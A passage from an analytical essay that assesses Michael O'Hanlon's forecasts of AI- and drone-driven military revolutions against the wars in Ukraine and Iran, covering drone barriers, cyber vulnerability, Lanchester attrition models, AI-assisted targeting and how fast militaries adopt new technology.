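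But NATO would try to clear a single lane rather than attack at random. It would need to destroy only the four or five drones in each line that could reach the lane, or 20 to 25 out of 200. That would open the barrier if the remaining drones stayed where they were.

Autonomy matters here because drones that can move can close the lane again, so NATO has to keep clearing it. O'Hanlon pointed out that they would not need to locate the gap. If NATO jammed their communications, they could still change position periodically on a preset program and "play the odds". That takes reliable navigation but very little artificial intelligence. AI would add more if the drones had to detect a gap, coordinate which of them should fill it, or tell a troop transport from a decoy or a neutral cargo ship.

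Most of the threat in this example therefore comes from having many cheap weapons, and much of the rest from simple mobility. O'Hanlon concluded that robotics and AI could be very important by 2040 without anything like a "terminator". His arithmetic supports this conclusion better for robotics than for AI.

O'Hanlon's calculation is incomplete. He judged that existing batteries could get a drone from Kaliningrad to Riga, but he did not work out how long it could wait there or how often it could move. He cited a RAND study that rated the maturity of such networks at only 1 to 3 on a scale of 9, though he thought most of the parts were already available. NATO could also destroy the drones before Russia released them, hunt them with its own swarms, or land its troops in France, Germany or the Netherlands and send them east by road and rail. He still expected NATO to win a conventional war,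 but he worried that Russia might doubt NATO would accept the delay and danger, and so might risk the attack.

### The first blow

O'Hanlon's 2022 brief centers on the same worry, that an enemy might need to stop American forces only for a while. He argued that any military revolution before 2040 would be a digital one. He thought that for an established power like the United States, the danger of a paralyzing attack mattered at least as much as the chance to build new weapons. The worst case was a "disabling first blow" that gave an aggressor time to achieve its aims before America and its allies could recover.

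In the ChinaTalk interview, he compared this with Pearl Harbor. Japan hoped in 1941 to disable the Pacific fleet for long enough that Americans would decide the war was not worth fighting, rather than to conquer the United States. A modern attacker, such as China while seizing Taiwan, might strike command networks, railroads, ports and airfields with a similar aim. O'Hanlon therefore advised the Pentagon to think about the resilience of its systems at least as much as their lethality.

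Most of his evidence of weakness showed ordinary carelessness. SolarWinds, a software company whose breach compromised thousands of businesses, had used "solarwinds123" as a key password. A ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 caused fuel shortages. He also gave defenders some credit because detection had improved dramatically and the military's Cyber Command had thwarted Russian attempts to interfere in the 2018 midterm elections.

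In the Brookings essay he had expected many NATO weapons to be harder to hack by 2040, because the alliance would have had two decades to fix problems that everyone now understood. He was less hopeful about the civilian power, transport and communications systems that armed forces depend on. He also predicted automated attacks that would keep adapting their tactics to the defenses they met. These attacks would give AI a more direct role than it has in the Riga example, but he did not estimate how much damage they could do.

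O'Hanlon's evidence does not fully support the claim that a revolution would have to be digital. The 2022 brief covers communications, computers, robotics and cyber vulnerability, and contrasts them with slow progress in vehicles, ships, planes and rockets. It does not discuss biological weapons, although he had seen the basis for revolutionary change there in 2018.

His advice on resilience holds up better because it makes sense whether or not a revolution comes, but it is hard for an organization to follow. In 2017 officers at Fort Benning, the Army's center for infantry and armor, told O'Hanlon they were studying how a brigade of several thousand soldiers could fight alone for an extended period if an enemy cut it off from headquarters. He noted that by 2022 it was unclear whether the Army had kept this training a priority.

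## Ukraine, Iran and the test of battlefield AI, 2022 to 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to a long war between large armies, something O'Hanlon's earlier evidence from Iraq and Afghanistan had not included. By August 2026 he believed that cheap drones had "revolutionized the close fight", meaning combat between ground forces at or near the front line. He thought this had a lot to do with the nearly static front in Ukraine, and he expected other wars to look different.

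He discussed this on a Defense & Aerospace Report podcast, *Brooking's Michael O'Hanlon on Lessons from the Ukraine and Iran Wars* (2026). Laird (2026) describes the interview in detail in *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*, but he uses it to support his own theory of how to design armed forces, so his paraphrases are less reliable than his direct quotations.

### The static front

According to Laird, O'Hanlon thinks mass-produced drones have taken over much of the work of artillery in Ukraine. Almost nothing can move unseen along a front of about 600 miles, and the tank is no longer the main killing machine there. Fixed lines make this possible because each side knows where to put its drones. A defender who does not know where an attack will come cannot station tens of thousands of first-person-view drones (which a pilot steers through an onboard camera) along every possible route.

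But it is unclear whether the static front made drones so effective or drones made the front static. Andriy Zagorodnyuk (2026), Ukraine's defense minister from 2019 to 2020, gives more weight to the second explanation in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*. He argues that constant surveillance and cheap precise weapons now make any large movement of troops dangerous.

The order of events partly supports O'Hanlon. The front had mostly settled by the end of 2022, before either side was flying millions of drones. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed a thinly defended border and advanced quickly into Russia's Kursk region. But Russian drones attacked their supply roads, and by the following spring Russia had retaken most of the ground. Mines, trenches and artillery probably stopped the armies first, and drones have since made it very hard for them to advance again. If so, a war that starts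 with rapid movement could still come to resemble the one in Ukraine.

O'Hanlon sees Korea as the closest match, because both sides have had decades to fortify a largely static front. He imagines NATO counterattacking in the Baltics from the flank, through allied or even Ukrainian territory, while both sides jam each other's communications. But jamming would protect moving troops less than it did in 2022. Russia uses many drones that trail a fiber-optic cable and need no radio link, and many Ukrainian drones can fly the last several hundred meters to a target on their own.

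A war over Taiwan would be different because it would be fought mostly at sea. O'Hanlon would jam the signals from Chinese satellites, use decoys and false radio emissions, and keep American forces far enough offshore that short-range drones could not find them. He calls submarines "one of our great aces in the hole" because they are still hard to detect underwater, for the reasons he gave in 2000. He does not expect quantum computing to change this soon.

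His advice on equipment is just as conservative. He is comfortable with upgrading the Abrams tank and with the Army's competition for a new infantry fighting vehicle. He would keep a new tiltrotor aircraft to carry troops and leave scouting to drones.

### Transparency without new sensors

The war has nevertheless weakened O'Hanlon's conclusion in 2000 that sensors would not make the battlefield transparent. Near the front in Ukraine, they have come close to doing so. Zagorodnyuk describes Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors, electronic intelligence and individual soldiers into one shared picture. The time between spotting a target and hitting it has fallen to minutes, and sometimes seconds.

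Ukraine put ordinary cameras on huge numbers of cheap aircraft and connected them with broadband internet, which required no new kind of sensor. O'Hanlon could have been right to grade most sensors "moderate" and still have been wrong about transparency on this battlefield. He had made the same kind of mistake with robotics.

The United States has also lost much of its lead in battlefield surveillance. According to Laird, O'Hanlon pointed out that Iran used Russian surveillance help to carry out precise strikes on Gulf states in 2026. In the earlier Gulf wars, American forces had that kind of advantage almost to themselves.

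### The Army's drone battalion

O'Hanlon was cautious about other wars, but he still took learning from this one seriously. In November 2025 the US Army assigned a battalion in Europe to study dedicated drone forces, including Ukraine's, and pass on the lessons, according to Military Times' *US Army to end experimental drone battalion in Europe* (2026). The battalion had around 600 soldiers from the 173rd Airborne Brigade. In August 2026 the Army decided that it would return to being airborne infantry after a large exercise in August and September.

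General Randy George, the previous Army chief, had set up the battalion, and his acting successor, General Christopher LaNeve, ended it. TechRadar's *US Army is phasing out its futuristic drone and robot assault battalion* reported that O'Hanlon told the Wall Street Journal any setback to George's work would be "deeply regretful and dangerous". On the podcast he did not claim to know LaNeve's reasons, but he worried that new leaders tend to drop their predecessors' projects. In a September 1 letter published by Senator Shaheen's office (2026), lawmakers asked the Army for the data and analysis behind the decision.

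The Army says it is still committed to drones and will use the battalion's findings. It could reasonably decide to spread drones through all its infantry instead of concentrating them in one unit. But O'Hanlon's account of military revolutions makes the decision look risky. If organization matters as much as equipment, an army needs units whose job is to find out how to use the equipment, and this battalion had less than a year to do that.

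### Evolution or revolution?

In February 2024 Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concluded in *Evolution Not Revolution* that drones had transformed the battlefield in Ukraine through evolution. The numbers have changed a lot since then. Ukraine reportedly made and used 4 million drones in 2025. Zagorodnyuk writes that drone units make up 20 percent of the force's personnel and cause more than 80 percent of enemy casualties.

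Those figures imply that a soldier in a drone unit causes about 16 times as many casualties as a soldier elsewhere. That ratio overstates the value of drones, since other soldiers hold ground, lay mines and help find targets. Still, such a force would be hard to describe as an ordinary army with some drones added.

Zagorodnyuk thinks the change is a revolution in military affairs. His test is whether new technology makes established doctrine unreliable and forces lasting changes in how armies organize. He points out that Russia has largely given up attacking in large formations and now sends groups of a few soldiers. Ukrainian units repair and modify their own drones, sometimes within days of learning that a design has stopped working. Control of the upper sky no longer protects troops on the ground, because small drones fly beneath it.

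Ukraine still needs tanks and artillery, and he does not claim that drones have made them useless. He argues that earlier RMAs also left many old weapons in service. Thomas Greenwood, a retired Marine colonel, is more skeptical. In *What Military Revolution?*, Greenwood notes that drones have given both sides significant tactical advantages. That explains why neither has won, but it does not rule out a revolution. To measure how much drones add, one would have to see an army with drones fight a similar army without them.

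O'Hanlon and Zagorodnyuk largely agree about what is happening at the front, and much of their dispute is about what counts as an RMA. The war in Ukraine qualifies if an RMA only has to overturn the way armies fight along a fixed line. A stricter definition would require it to make older ways of fighting obsolete in most major wars, which nobody has shown yet.

They do disagree on one factual question, how far the changes would carry over to a war of movement or to an army with a strong air force. The war in Ukraine cannot settle this, because neither side controls the skies. The 2026 war with Iran settles only part of it. American aircraft dominated the air and Iran still hit American bases, but there was no large ground campaign.

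Paul Scharre of CNAS argues in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that drones and AI are eroding America's military advantage because everyone can get them. Ukraine makes 4 million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. American forces have also fired $4 million Patriot missiles at Iranian Shahed drones that cost about $35,000 each. Scharre could be right about who benefits whether or not these changes amount to a revolution in military affairs.

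His cost comparison depends heavily on the weapons chosen. A newer American interceptor, the Merops, costs about $15,000, less than half the price of a $35,000 Shahed. But Scharre also mentions a $7,000 estimate for the Shahed, which would make the Merops about twice as expensive as its target.

Scharre and O'Hanlon seem to disagree about the consequences of running low on missiles. The United States used roughly half of its Patriots in the Iran war, and Scharre thinks this leaves its forces vulnerable in Asia and Europe. O'Hanlon accepts that people are dying because Ukraine is short of interceptors. But he says the United States has enough antiship weapons to "sink every ship in the Chinese amphibious fleet several times over", and he doubts that the number of Patriots would decide whether China invades Taiwan. This answers only part of Scharre's worry, because antiship weapons do not protect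 the bases that American forces would need.

### What AI might add

Most of the drones in these arguments need little AI. Zagorodnyuk himself warns that fully autonomous weapons are immature and often disappoint in battle, and that much of the intelligence in drone warfare still comes from people. The case for an AI-driven revolution is mostly about future developments.

Burdette and colleagues (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, tried to make that case easier to examine. Their report for the RAND Corporation, a research organization, looks separately at quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralized versus decentralized command, and cyber offense versus defense. Their method resembles O'Hanlon's, except that they examine contests between two sides instead of grading individual technologies.

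On quantity, the report uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the time of the First World War. A force's strength in this model is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes an example in which 300 excellent autonomous fighters, with a nine-to-one advantage in quality, meet 950 simpler ones:

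- The excellent fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000.
- The simpler fighters have a strength of 950², or 902,500. They win with about 300 aircraft left.

RAND estimates that a robotic fighter could cost 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20. At that ratio, 950 robotic fighters would cost about two-thirds as much as 300 J-20s.

The square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy. If the same aircraft met in separate duels, strength would be quality times numbers, and the smaller force would win by 2,700 to 950. AI's value here therefore depends on whether it can coordinate a swarm well enough to concentrate its fire, including when the enemy is jamming it.

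The report predicts that AI will help forces hide from an enemy more than many people think. Software could run large numbers of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops while no satellite is overhead. This prediction fits O'Hanlon's advice for Taiwan better than it fits the Ukrainian front. The report also notes that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This is weak support for its prediction, because computers often find good enough answers to NP-hard problems and may do so in a typical battle.

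The report's other two findings are less dramatic. The first is that commanders will probably keep setting goals and leaving the details to subordinates, because local units will still know things that headquarters does not. The second is that AI might eventually help defenders more than attackers in cyber conflict by writing software with fewer flaws.

### AI in the war with Iran

AI had a much larger role in the war with Iran than it has in most Ukrainian drones. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 39 days, from February 28 to April 8, 2026. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that they used AI to combine intelligence, help rank targets and assemble strike packages. Scharre thinks this was probably the first significant use of large language models on the battlefield. The models ran inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir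 program that collects intelligence in one place.

The difference AI made is harder to judge. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to as little as seconds. A reporter interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* said that American forces hit a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, but that AI may not have been the reason. The forces also had months of planning and a very large air force to draw on. A proper test would compare the speed and accuracy of planning with and without AI, and in June Scharre was still urging the Pentagon to carry out detailed assessments like this.

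The outcome of the war does not settle the question either. When Scharre wrote, Iran's government was still in power and had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz. Arquilla (2026) concludes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed again, even with AI. That is good evidence that faster targeting does not guarantee victory. But AI may have worked well in a campaign that could not achieve its political aims by bombing.

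Nothing here met O'Hanlon's stricter definition of a revolution. The United States used AI to speed up a familiar kind of air campaign, which it had already made much faster between 1991 and 2003. Iran's response was arguably newer. It launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. Most of that relied on large numbers of cheap weapons.

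The Pentagon has also found it easier to give people AI than to reorganize around it. According to Scharre, three million military and civilian staff have access to language models, and more than a million have used them. But Replicator, a program begun in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly, produced only hundreds. Steckler's Carnegie Endowment study, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), uses autonomous drones as a test case and identifies eight bottlenecks to adoption. Daniels adds in *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (2026) that future forces will often have poor connections or none, and that getting troops to trust AI is a separate problem from buying it.

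O'Hanlon has said little in public about current AI models. His main recent essay on AI, Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, supports the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should never decide to launch a nuclear war. He discusses three Cold War crises in which a person showed more restraint than official doctrine called for. In September 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five incoming American missiles and judged it false because a real attack would have been much larger.

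O'Hanlon argues that an AI system trained on the doctrine of the day might have chosen war. He admits that a very good system might have advised restraint, perhaps more reliably than some people. His essay is a sensible argument for keeping the decision with humans, but he does not examine what any existing model can do, so it is little help in judging whether AI will transform ordinary warfare.

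### Is twenty years too long?

O'Hanlon's forecasts assume that much of what armed forces will use in 20 years is already visible in laboratories. That assumption still works well for ships, aircraft and armored vehicles. The Abrams tank, which he wants to keep upgrading, entered service in 1980.

The assumption is true of AI in a sense, but much less useful. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, a year before O'Hanlon's second forecast, so he could have found it by surveying laboratories. But nobody could have told from the paper that the American military would be using models based on it to plan airstrikes within nine years. Hobbyists were already flying small camera drones in 2017, and few people expected them to replace artillery.

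New AI capabilities also spread very quickly. Scharre cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that, as of October 2025, the best models anyone could download were only three months behind the most advanced ones. On that measure, any army could get a capability about three months after a leading company had it. A single grade for AI over 20 years doesn't show the dozens of such steps within that period.

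Software flaws are a practical example, and they bear on O'Hanlon's fear of a disabling cyberattack. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because of its hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses first. Scharre reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, estimated that month that equally strong hacking abilities would be openly available within 12 to 18 months. An armed force that needs several years to replace vulnerable software would still be exposed at that point.

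The best defense of O'Hanlon's long horizon is that armed forces change much more slowly than AI does. For instance, the US Navy turned its planned carrier-based combat drone into a tanker that refuels piloted jets. Scharre attributes this to a wish to protect pilots' jobs, so a better AI model would not have changed the decision.

But militaries can sometimes field equipment quickly. Ukraine can change a drone in weeks because its soldiers work directly with the manufacturers and delay is dangerous in wartime. Even the Pentagon fielded 10,000 armored trucks in about a year and a half after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them a priority in 2007. Units didn't have to change much about how they fought to use the trucks, so this example shows more about how fast the Pentagon can buy equipment than about how fast it can reorganize around AI.
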